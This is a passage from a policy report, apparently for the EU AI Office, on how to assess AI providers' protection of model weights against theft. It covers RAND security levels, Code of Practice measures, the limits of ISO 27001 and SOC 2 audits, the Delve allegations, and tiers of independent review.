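| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

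An insider has far less money than a syndicate but belongs in the SL3 row because access makes up for the difference. RAND grouped the two because defending against them costs about the same, though the defences only partly overlap.

"Protected against state actors" could refer to either of the last two rows, whose budgets differ by a factor of 100. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type operations. A provider that makes this claim should say which row it means.

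RAND also estimated how often each attacker would succeed with 38 methods, based on interviews and workshops with experts. The estimates assume an average technology company with only SL1 security, except that where a method is aimed at a particular defence, the company has that defence. RAND gave these ranges for some of the methods:

| Method | Syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
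|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading staff | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Drawing on a stock of unknown software flaws | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Defeating the physical security of hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

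These figures are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. Each figure is the chance that one step brings the attacker closer to the weights, which is easier than stealing them. But a state can try repeatedly. If ten independent operations each had a 10% chance of getting the weights, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

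The AI Office can use the table to decide what to ask for. Criminals can bribe staff about as well as a standard state operation can, so even a provider that aims only for SL3 should already have evidence of its defences against bribery. Criminals rarely get an agent hired, but states often do, so a provider that claims to resist states needs much better evidence that it can avoid hiring agents.

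### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures a company would need. At SL3, the company assumes the attacker is already an insider or knows a software flaw that nobody else does. It keeps the weights on dedicated, centrally managed machines, and staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. It runs an insider-threat programme, hires an elite outside team to attack its systems, and has two independent layers of security so that one failure does not expose the weights.

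At SL4, software is no longer enough for the most critical protections, because a state may know several ways to break it. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights and protects the monitoring logs. Confidential computing protects the weights in use by having the chip shield data from the rest of the machine while processing it. Nobody may take personal devices near the weights. The security team needs experience with state attackers, and the company vets its investors. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security.

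At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except in production use, and have eight independent layers of security. Everyone who enters is supervised, executives and staff who handle sensitive material get personal protection, and overall security is equivalent to that required by the American rules for top-secret intelligence. Even then, RAND says only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024 and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

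RAND did not intend the levels as a standard, so a claim to "meet SL3" is the provider's own judgement. Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut authorised access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Because a provider can reasonably depart from RAND's list, the Office will learn more by asking which measures are missing and what replaces them than by asking which level the provider meets.

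RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. A Security Goal that covers "foreign intelligence services" may leave out the home country's own service, which has the easiest access to the company's staff and buildings.

### Work on the higher levels since 2024

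*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to turn the top security level into requirements for AI data centres. Its references include American government rules on secure facilities for intelligence work, shielding against radio emissions, and cryptographic hardware. The standard is only a first revision, so the Office can draw questions from it but can hardly fault a provider for not meeting it.

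It may already be possible to build something close to SL5 for limited purposes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running finished models behind one-way data links, with formally verified components, and argues that companies could build it today from proven technologies. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A provider with millions of online customers can fairly object that it could not run its main service this way, but the objection is weaker for a copy of the weights that it keeps only as a backup.

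*AI Security Priorities* (2026) still ranks protecting weights against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's scale to the techniques behind the models. Employees can pass these techniques on in conversation. They note that a company might aim for SL4 for its weights but only SL2 for its techniques. A provider that quotes a level should therefore say whether that level applies to its weights, its techniques or both.

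Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. The Code defines its non-state attacker partly by a budget of €1 million, and an attacker can do more hacking with that budget if a model does some of the work. A provider that tested its defences against such an attacker in 2024 may therefore need to test them again, even though its Security Goal has not changed.

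### What developers say they can stop

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that nobody publicly states which security level a developer has reached, and offers only a personal estimate. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which does not meet even RAND's benchmark for SL2.

Some developers have named the attackers they had in mind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 covered criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. In August 2025, xAI claimed enough security to stop a motivated non-state actor. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 recommended RAND security levels for future models according to their capabilities, up to SL4 for a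 model that could automate AI research. It did not give the level Google had reached.

None of these three documents claimed that the company could stop a top-priority state operation. Companies revise such policies often, so the Office should ask for the version in force on the date of the request and compare it with the Security Goal. If the public policy excludes targeted attacks by states but the Security Goal includes "all expected threat actors", the provider should explain the difference.

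A provider that openly excludes state attackers helps the Office, because the exclusion settles what the provider's evidence can show and leaves the legal question of whether such protection is "adequate" for that model. A provider that claims SL4 has more to prove, including that it has the required hardware protections in place.

### What a signatory has already sent

Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, the security part of a signatory's Model Report describes:

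- the Security Goal
- all the security measures the provider has implemented
- how these measures meet the goal, and how far they follow international standards or guidance such as RAND's
- the reasons for any departure from the safeguards listed in Appendix 4, and how the alternatives achieve the same objective

The Model Report also outlines any new security measures the provider plans for models it will develop over the next six months. The Safety and Security Framework sets out in general terms what security the provider would need at each level of risk. The Office can compare the two. If a new model has reached a higher risk level but its Model Report describes the same defences as before, either those defences were already enough for the higher level or the provider has not added the security its framework calls for.

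These are descriptions, so a provider can report that it keeps a register of all copies of the weights without attaching the register. A good request therefore quotes the relevant sentence from the Model Report and asks for the record it describes.

Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. There may be none, because Appendix 4.5 calls for outside reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the provider judges whether its own expertise is adequate. If no outsider evaluated the model, Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to explain why, but no rule requires the same explanation when no outsider reviewed security. The Office should ask whether a security review took place and, if not, who decided that internal expertise was adequate.

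Signatories must give the Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.7 allows redactions only if national security laws that apply to the provider require them. It doesn't specify which country's laws, so an American or Chinese provider could rely on those of its own country. Trade secrecy doesn't justify redacting the Model Report, but Measure 10.2 lets a provider remove sensitive commercial information from the summary it publishes, along with anything that would weaken its security. The Office should therefore always work from the Model Report rather than the summary.

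If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must include the reasons the risks are acceptable but need not describe the security measures, so for about three weeks after a release, the Office may have no current account of how the signatory protects the new weights.

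It may also go out of date. A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. It also sends an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, behaviour and uses have stayed the same. A company could move its weights to a new data centre without changing the model, so the Office should ask which security arrangements have changed since the last report.

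### Records that signatories keep for the Office

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep up-to-date, detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations, and the safety mitigations, and to supply them on request. Providers must keep these documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

That list omits security mitigations. The Code uses "safety mitigations" for measures under Commitment 5, such as output filtering, whereas protection against theft falls under Commitment 6. A signatory could therefore fully document how its chatbot refuses dangerous questions and argue that the list does not require it to document who can copy the weights.

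A later paragraph of Measure 10.1 probably fills the gap. It requires signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their systemic risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can prove to the Office that they follow the Code. The glossary expressly counts security mitigations as systemic risk mitigations. Signatories must also keep track of their reasons for choosing a particular best practice or more advanced method if they rely on it to comply.

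This paragraph gives the Office less than the list does. The provider only has to "keep track" of the information, may store it in different places, and can wait for a request before compiling it. The ten-year rule comes directly after the list, so a provider could argue that it does not apply to this later paragraph. When the Office requests security records, it should cite the later paragraph and ask early on how long the provider keeps each type of record.

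### From safeguard to record

Appendix 4 contains the safeguards. The Code rarely specifies what paperwork each should produce, but most leave some trace if a company actually uses them. Read with Commitment 6, the "unreleased" weights in Sections 4.2 and 4.3 are those the public cannot download, whether the model is on sale or still in development.

| Appendix | Safeguard | Record it should leave |
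|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Strong login checks and network access control | Current settings, and a list of accounts and devices with exceptions |
| 4.1 | Rules for removable media such as USB sticks | The policy, approved exceptions and blocked attempts |
| 4.1 | Regular software updates | Dates when each fix came out and when the company installed it |
| 4.2 | Registry of all devices and locations that store weights | The registry, with its history of changes |
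| 4.2 | Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | The alert rules, past alerts and the outcome of each |
| 4.2 | Encryption, with keys on a dedicated security chip | An inventory of keys, where each is stored and what can use it |
| 4.2 | Decryption only into temporary memory | A system design and settings showing which programs can decrypt |
| 4.2 | Confidential computing | The chips' signed reports confirming which software they ran |
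| 4.2 | Restricted entry to data centres, and inspections | Entry logs and inspection reports |
| 4.3 | Access only for approved people and software, with a check at least every six months | Dated reviews, including the access that each one removed |
| 4.3 | Security review of software that can reach the weights | Review reports, with findings and repairs |
| 4.3 | Limits on how fast data can leave | The limits, changes to them and attempts to exceed them |
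| 4.3 | Few people with direct access | The number of such people, month by month |
| 4.4 | Background checks | Dates of checks, by role or code number |
| 4.4 | Training on insider threats | Completion dates |
| 4.4 | Isolated environments for models | Their settings, and any escapes or blocked attempts |
| 4.5 | Independent reviews, and red teams | Contracts, reports and lists of repairs |
| 4.5 | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Reports received and time taken to fix each flaw |
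| 4.5 | Integrity tests of staff | Test dates and overall results |
| 4.5 | Intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices | A list of covered devices, to compare with the full inventory |
| 4.5 | A team that responds to intrusions | Case records, with times of detection and response |

A missing record does not prove a breach of the Code. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, and phase in safeguards as its models become more capable. Confidential computing, the reviews, red teams and rewards are required only "as appropriate". But the signatory must justify each departure in its Model Report, so if a record is missing and the report mentions no alternative, the signatory either never had the safeguard or left something out of the report.

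The safeguards span several RAND levels. Strong passwords belong to SL2, checking each device before it joins the network belongs to SL3, and confidential computing and integrity tests belong to SL4. A provider could have every safeguard in the table and still lack the four independent layers or the investor vetting that RAND lists for SL4, so complying with Appendix 4 does not show that a provider could stop a state.

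### Providers that have not signed

A provider outside the Code has no Security Goal and has sent the Office no Model Report. But any company that runs a large AI service will have internal documents that serve similar purposes, such as a threat model, a risk register, security policies, a system inventory and answers to large customers' security questionnaires. The provider may also have published a safety policy, since a 2025 California law requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

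The Commission's guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. If a provider has done this, the comparison is the best document to ask for first. If not, the Office can draw on Measures 6.1 and 7.3 to ask which attackers the provider's defences aim to stop, which ones it has decided not to address, and how it protects each place where the weights are stored. The provider may answer in its own terms, but it should state the people, time, money and prior access it assumes an attacker has.

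## ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports

A provider that has to show how it protects its models will probably start with an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report, because it already has both for its business customers. The certificate confirms that the company manages information security in an organised way. The report gives an accountant's opinion on safeguards that the company has described. Either can be accurate but have little to do with model weights, because the company chooses which systems the auditor examines.

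### How a company gets an ISO 27001 certificate

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, the routine by which a company finds its security risks, decides how to treat them and checks that it has done so. The standard does not set a level of security that the company must reach. The company and its certifier go through these steps:

1. The company defines the scope, meaning the services, sites and staff that the system covers.
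2. It assesses the risks within that scope and plans how to treat each one. The managers responsible approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
3. It compares the plan with 93 controls (safeguards such as background checks or encryption) in an annex to the standard. A Statement of Applicability records which controls it uses, which it leaves out, and why.
4. The certifier reads these documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The company must correct serious failures before it gets the certificate but can correct minor ones later.

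A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and reassesses the whole system before renewal.

The certifier should be accredited, meaning that a national body has checked its competence and independence. *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022), from the British accreditation body UKAS, lists the standards that the American firm Schellman may certify companies against, including ISO 27001. Unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, so the Office should check who accredited the certifier and whether the certificate is still valid. Schellman has a public directory for this, searchable by company name or certificate number.

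An ISO 27001 certificate can stop being valid before its printed expiry date. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Anthology, an education software company, gives an expiry date in September 2026. But it refers to the 2013 edition of the standard, and certificates for that edition stopped being valid at the end of October 2025. Anthology may well have a newer certificate.

Certifiers limit what their certificates promise. A-LIGN adds that its certificate does not imply that any of the company's products, processes or services are certified. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024) for Google, which applies a cloud extension of ISO 27001, disclaims any assurance about Google's performance because the certifier checked only samples. These disclaimers are partly legal caution, but they are also correct, because certifiers mainly check whether a company follows its own plan. A company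 could decide to accept the risk of theft by a state, follow that plan perfectly, and still get its certificate.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed the SOC 2 report for companies that provide services to other companies. The company describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is fair. An independent accounting firm then gives its opinion. For example, Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* reports that Ernst & Young's audit of Amazon Web Services evaluates 92 controls, including ones for encrypted transfers and software development.

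SOC 2 reports come in two types. Suppose a company's rule is that people who leave lose their access within a day. In a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of this control as of one date, meaning whether the rule would work if staff followed it. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests the control's operating effectiveness, meaning whether staff followed the rule over a period, usually three to twelve months. For some of the people who left, the auditor might compare their last day with the day their accounts closed. A Type I report is of little use to the Office unless the company or the system is new.

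The company also chooses which criteria the SOC 2 report covers, although security is compulsory. RSM's *Cyberthreats and the rise of SOC 2* lists five: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security and confidentiality matter most for model weights, while availability mostly concerns whether the service stays online.

The auditor judges the controls against what the company has promised its customers. Customers mostly want their own data kept safe, so an auditor can test dozens of controls on customer data without considering whether someone could steal the model weights.

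A company may exclude its subcontractors from the audit for its SOC 2 report, which auditors call a carve-out. The report then lists the controls that the subcontractors are supposed to have, but the auditor does not test them. If a provider rents its servers, the audit may not cover physical access to the data centre or the hosting company's engineers.

The auditor's opinion can take four forms. An unqualified opinion means the controls met the criteria in all important respects. A qualified opinion names an area where they did not. An adverse opinion means the failures were widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence.

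SOC 2 reports with an unqualified opinion often still contain exceptions, which are individual tests that a control failed. For example, an auditor might find that three of 25 former employees kept their accounts for a month after leaving. The auditor may reasonably consider this too minor to change the opinion, but it could be the most useful line in the report for the Office. The company can print a response beside each exception, and the auditor normally does not check whether it is true.

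### What the leading providers list

OpenAI publishes more about scope than most providers. *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight of its business products, six of which are in scope for SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and a related privacy standard. Those six are the API, the coding assistant Codex, and the versions of ChatGPT for enterprises, education, healthcare and teachers. The list has no row for training clusters, research systems or weight storage.

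According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and uses every criterion except processing integrity. The previous report covered the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between them. The portal gives a narrower scope for ISO 27001, naming only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. One page may be older than the other, but the Office should rely on the certificate itself.

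OpenAI's *Security & privacy* also lists two credentials that are less relevant than they sound. OpenAI's ISO 42001 certificate covers AI models as well as products, but the standard is about managing AI responsibly, and theft is at most a small part of it. Its Level 1 listing in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry is a self-assessment.

Other providers publish less:

- Anthropic lists ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and SOC 2 Types I and II on a page about commercial products such as Claude for Work. It offers the documents on request.
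- Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?* answers yes to both, without giving a scope.
- xAI's *Security* page claims SOC 2 Type II and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust centre.

TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise as running inside a production environment that an auditor assessed under SOC 2 Type II. The servers in that environment need the model's weights to answer customers, so the audited systems probably hold at least one copy of the released weights. This gives such a report some relevance to weight theft. But the provider may have other copies on training clusters, in backups and in researchers' storage, and a thief could take whichever copy is least protected.

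The scope of Google's certificate is public but hard to interpret. The certificate runs to nine pages and lists more than 100 data centres, but it covers only products for enterprise customers and the data in those products. One such product is Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models. A listed data centre may also contain machines that train Google's own models, but the scope does not cover those machines. The list of subsidiaries does not include Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, although some of its staff may work for a listed company. The certificate dates from November 2024, so Google has probably updated it since.

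### Which papers to request

An ISO 27001 certificate is less informative than the documents behind it. The Office should ask for those documents, most of which the provider already needed for the audit.

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate with its scope pages | Products, sites and companies covered, the edition of the standard, and the accreditor |
| Statement of Applicability | The version that the certificate cites, and any controls the company left out |
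| Risk assessment and treatment plan | Whether theft of weights by a state appears, and who accepted the remaining risk |
| Latest certification and surveillance audit reports | Sites visited, failures found and dates of correction |
| Full SOC 2 Type II report | System description, period, criteria, carve-outs, exceptions and opinion |
| The cloud host's SOC 2 report | Whether it covers the right data centres and the controls that the provider's report assumes |
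| Bridge letter | Changes since the audit period ended, as the company's own managers describe them |

The system description is a better place to start reading a SOC 2 report than the opinion, where most people begin. The reports are hard to understand even for people who use them at work. *SOC for Cybersecurity SOC 2® for Service Organizations* (2024) found that industry considers them useful but wants the American Institute of CPAs to make them clearer.

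The Office can check an audit's scope most quickly by comparing it with the list of places where the provider stores weights. Signatories of the Code should already have such a list, since Appendix 4.2 calls for a registry of devices and locations. The Office can ask the provider to mark each entry as inside or outside the scope of each audit. If a provider stores weights in twelve places and the auditors examined two, the Office knows that the audits don't cover the other ten.

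Researchers often have broader access to weights than the engineers who run the commercial service, but the auditor may have sampled only the engineers' accounts. The Office should also ask which accounts the auditor chose its sample from, and whether they included those of research staff and contractors.

The controls in the Statement of Applicability most relevant to theft of model weights are staff screening (6.1), privileged access rights (8.2) and data leakage prevention (8.12). An entry such as "8.12: applicable, implemented" doesn't show how the company prevents leaks. The company might block large transfers from the servers that hold its weights, or it might only scan outgoing email for credit card numbers. The Office has to ask which tool the company uses and whether it runs on the systems that hold the weights.

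Providers commission ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits to assure customers about the service they buy, so leaving research systems out of scope is not a sign of bad faith. But a provider can't use these audits as evidence about systems that the audits didn't cover.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely check every record. Suppose a company granted access to its model storage 2,000 times in a year, and the auditor picks 25 of these grants at random to see whether a manager approved each one. If 40 of the grants (2%) lacked approval, each one the auditor picks has a 98% chance of being approved, so the chance that the auditor finds nothing wrong is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

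At the usual 95% confidence, a clean sample of 25 therefore rules out only error rates above about 11%, or more than 200 bad grants out of 2,000. The auditor would have to check about 150 grants to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40 bad ones.

Auditors normally ask whether a process broadly works, and small samples suit that question. If 20% of access grants were improper, a sample of 25 would include at least one improper grant more than 99% of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the process is not failing on a large scale.

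An attacker may need only one bad account. An auditor who samples 25 of 2,000 grants has a 1.25% chance of drawing that account. If the account stays in place for three years and the auditor takes a fresh sample each year, the chance rises to only 3.7%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 1,900 grants.

The auditor might also sample the account and see nothing wrong with it. A spy who got a research job under false pretences would have a manager's approval like everyone else, and so would an honest employee whose password an intruder had stolen.

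For each important test, the Office should ask how many items there were, how many the auditor checked and how many failed. It can then ask the provider to compare all 2,000 grants with its approval records, which software can do in minutes. This would find every missing approval, but it still would not expose the agent with genuine papers.

### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

There is little good evidence either way. Researchers can't assign certificates at random, and the companies that seek them differ from those that don't. Some become certified because they have just been breached. ISMS.online's *Closing the resilience gap*, a software vendor's summary of a British government survey, lists ISO 27001 certification among the steps organisations are more likely to take after an incident. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could therefore make certificates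 look harmful.

A well-run company also discovers more of its breaches. S&P Global (2026) scored the published security programmes of 11,765 companies and found that those disclosing a breach scored higher on average than those stating they had none. Companies that disclosed nothing either way scored lowest. S&P Global warns that this is only a correlation, and differences in disclosure rules could explain part of it. But it shows why a low number of reported breaches is a poor measure of security.

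The most impressive figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a simpler British certificate that requires five basic controls. According to the *Cyber Essentials brochure*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), organisations with these controls are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. NCSC explains elsewhere that the data comes from the insurer whose free cover is bundled with the certificate. Careful organisations may be more likely to apply for the certificate, so it probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The controls were also designed to stop internet attacks that use publicly known tools, and an intelligence service has tools that nobody else knows about.

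Claims about ISO 27001 itself are weaker. PECB, which sells certification, published *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. Only about 24,000 companies worldwide had a certificate at the end of 2014. If one in twenty large companies was certified and certificates made no difference, a list of 20 large breaches would still have a 36% chance of containing no certified company. Pandey, in a student thesis, compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches. A sample of only breaches can suggest which controls failed, but it can't show how often certified companies avoid a breach.

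Investors seem to value ISO 27001 certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 certification announcements and found that share prices rose more than expected. The increase may reflect better security, but it may also reflect new customers who insist on a certificate.

Security controls probably help prevent breaches. Israeli firms that adopted more of them were less likely to suffer a breach, even after economists corrected for firms' tendency to invest in security after an attack. This supports asking which controls a provider has and where it applies them, but a certificate is only indirect evidence of either.

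Certified companies have lost data to state hackers. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) dates Microsoft's ISO 27001 registration, which covers Azure and other online services, back to 2011. In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials. It had access for about a month before the State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed. Later that year Russian intelligence guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account without multi-factor authentication, then read executives' email. Companies can easily leave test systems like that one outside an audit.

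Okta, which sells login software and had an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 reports, was also broken into in 2023. The intruder had access to its customer-support system for almost three weeks, and customers were again among the first to notice. These cases show that a company can pass its audits for years and still be open to a capable intruder. Certificates may still be useful, since nobody knows how many attacks the same controls stopped.

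### The allegations against Delve

Everything so far assumes that the auditor did the work. Delve is an American start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the company of fabricating evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions itself and sending customers to audit firms that approved the results without real checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

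The allegations rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, published by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports in which the auditors' conclusions were allegedly written in advance. It puts the price of Delve's packages at $6,000 to $15,000, well below what established auditors charge.

Delve disputes the claims and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Templates could plausibly explain identical descriptions and test procedures, which auditors do reuse, but not test results written before the tests took place, if that happened. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, considers the allegations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them.

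Several customers announced they were moving to competitors, and Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Neither fact proves that the reports were false, because customers and investors may leave to protect their own reputations. The affair is also weak evidence about audits by large, established firms.

The Office can check whether an audit was real without settling who is right about Delve. It can ask for the audit firm's licence, its latest peer review result and the dates of its tests. It can then pick five tests from the report and ask the provider for the evidence the auditor saw. A provider that went through a real audit should be able to find those records within days.

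The provider has its own reason to check certificates and reports before passing them on. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may be liable for it. Under the AI Act, a provider that passes on a false report could be fined for supplying incorrect information if it was negligent, for example by not asking how an audit could be finished in a few days.

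### Ordinary criminals and state attackers

The Office should still request these documents, which cost it almost nothing because the provider has already paid for them. Amtivo, a certifier, puts first-time ISO 27001 certification for a small company with one site at roughly £4,000. Large companies pay far more for SOC audits, which Schoenfeld associates with about $900,000 a year in extra audit fees, or roughly 3,000 hours of work. Accountants who spend that much time in a company's records can find problems that the Office's staff would miss.

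The documents are also easy to compare, because every company reports against the same controls or criteria. They show that a provider keeps a list of its systems, removes old accounts and records who approved what. Without these basic practices, a provider would struggle to answer the Office's harder questions.

A missing certificate can be more informative than a certificate. In a hypothetical example, 95% of well-run providers and 80% of badly run ones have a certificate. If the Office starts by assuming that a provider is equally likely to be either, a certificate raises the chance that it is well run from 50% to only 54%, while the lack of one lowers it to 20%. The same pattern holds whenever nearly all providers have the document. A provider may lack one for a good reason, such as being very new, selling nothing to businesses, or following its own country's scheme instead, so the Office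 should ask why before drawing a conclusion.

A current certificate and a clean Type II report are useful evidence of protection against ordinary criminals, provided that the scope includes the systems that hold the weights. Most criminals look for old software, reused passwords and forgotten accounts, which routine audits tend to find. The documents are therefore relevant mainly to SL1 and SL2 on RAND's scale. They give only partial support for SL3, which requires protections designed for the weights themselves.

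ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports establish very little about whether a provider can resist a state attacker. Neither standard requires the auditor to assume an attacker with unknown software flaws, a recruited employee and a year to work. An auditor can correctly confirm that a company encrypts its disks and reviews its accounts even while an intelligence service is using an approved account to copy the model weights. These documents also give no presumption of conformity, unlike compliance with a future harmonised European standard. A provider that wants to show more needs a security review designed around its model weights.

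The exception is the risk assessment behind the ISO certificate, which should record whether the provider considered theft by a state, how likely it thought this was, what it decided to do about it and which manager accepted the remaining risk. If the Security Goal that the provider sent to the Office covers theft by a state but the assessment does not, the people who run its security may never have worked towards that goal.

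## Independent security reviews and incident investigations

A provider can hire outside experts to judge the safeguards around its model weights, including those on research clusters and backups, which a standard audit may leave out. Such a review can be much better evidence than a certificate. But the provider usually decides what the reviewers may look at, and the Code may not require a review.

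### When the Code requires an outside review

Under Appendix 4.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate. Appendix 3.5 is stricter about tests of what a model can do. It requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one that already counts as safe, or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A provider with a strong security team can therefore lawfully have outsiders test its model without showing them where it stores the weights.

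Whether internal expertise is adequate depends on which attackers the provider's Security Goal covers. Appendix 4.5 seeks assurance that the safeguards meet that goal, so a provider whose goal includes state attackers needs people who can judge defences against them. The team that built the defences may have that experience and still overlook its own mistakes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of outside audits for the leading developers and consider internal audit departments too dependent on the company to give credible assurance on their own.

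If there is no outside review, the Office can ask a signatory for:

- its reasons for considering internal expertise adequate, including the internal reviewers' experience with state attackers
- the latest assessment of its Safety and Security Framework, due at least every 12 months, which must list each failure to follow the framework and the reasons
- what its internal auditors told the board about security
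- its own analyses of past security incidents

Incident reports may contain less security evidence than the Office expects. Signatories must send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The wording fits harm that a model causes, and the root-cause analysis centres on the model's outputs. If a spy copies the weights with a stolen password, there are no outputs to analyse. But the glossary counts access to the weights by any "unauthorised actor" as exfiltration, so a signatory should still report the theft. The Office can then ask how the spy got the password.

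*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors might not examine protection against theft, so the Office should ask each company whether its audit will cover this.

### What reviewers see and what they take on trust

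Companies use the phrase "independent review" for quite different work.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Design on paper | Policies, network diagrams, the list of expected attackers | That the safeguards exist and staff use them |
| Inspection of configurations | Settings on live systems, lists of accounts and permissions | That the company showed every system, and that the settings are the usual ones |
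| Compliance with the provider's own framework | The company's promises and its records of keeping them | That the framework covers the right attackers |
| Investigation after an incident | Surviving logs, messages and the memories of staff | That the records are complete and the intruder did not alter them |

A review on paper is still useful because it can find design flaws, which remain however carefully staff follow the design. For example, a reviewer can spot in a diagram if the people who approve copies of the weights can also change the approval software. The weakness is that the company writes all the evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. A high score shows only that a company made good promises. The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer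 2026* (2026), which credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

Inspecting configurations relies less on the provider's word. The reviewer can check whether the storage system blocks anyone from copying the weights without a second approval. The result depends on who chose the systems to inspect. If the provider did, it may have left out an old backup that nobody remembers. The reviewer should choose from the full registry of places where weights are stored, and compare that registry with the hosting company's bills, since a forgotten storage account usually still costs money.

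A review of whether a provider complies with its own framework can seem the most impressive while giving the least evidence of protection against attacks by states. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard, for example, excluded targeted attacks by states, so a reviewer could have found that Anthropic fully complied without considering such an attack.

Incident investigators are the only reviewers who see how the defences behaved against a real intruder. But they cannot investigate a theft that nobody has detected.

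### How far a reviewer can exclude deception

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence each audit justifies. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Main access | Deception by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | The model through its ordinary interface, a few internal documents, key staff | The auditor largely accepts what the company says |
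| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Deeper access to key systems, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | The auditor can find carelessness, but not a sustained effort to hide things |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | The auditor can find most of it, unless the company has corrupted the monitoring |
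| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The auditor can exclude it, apart from entirely new tricks |

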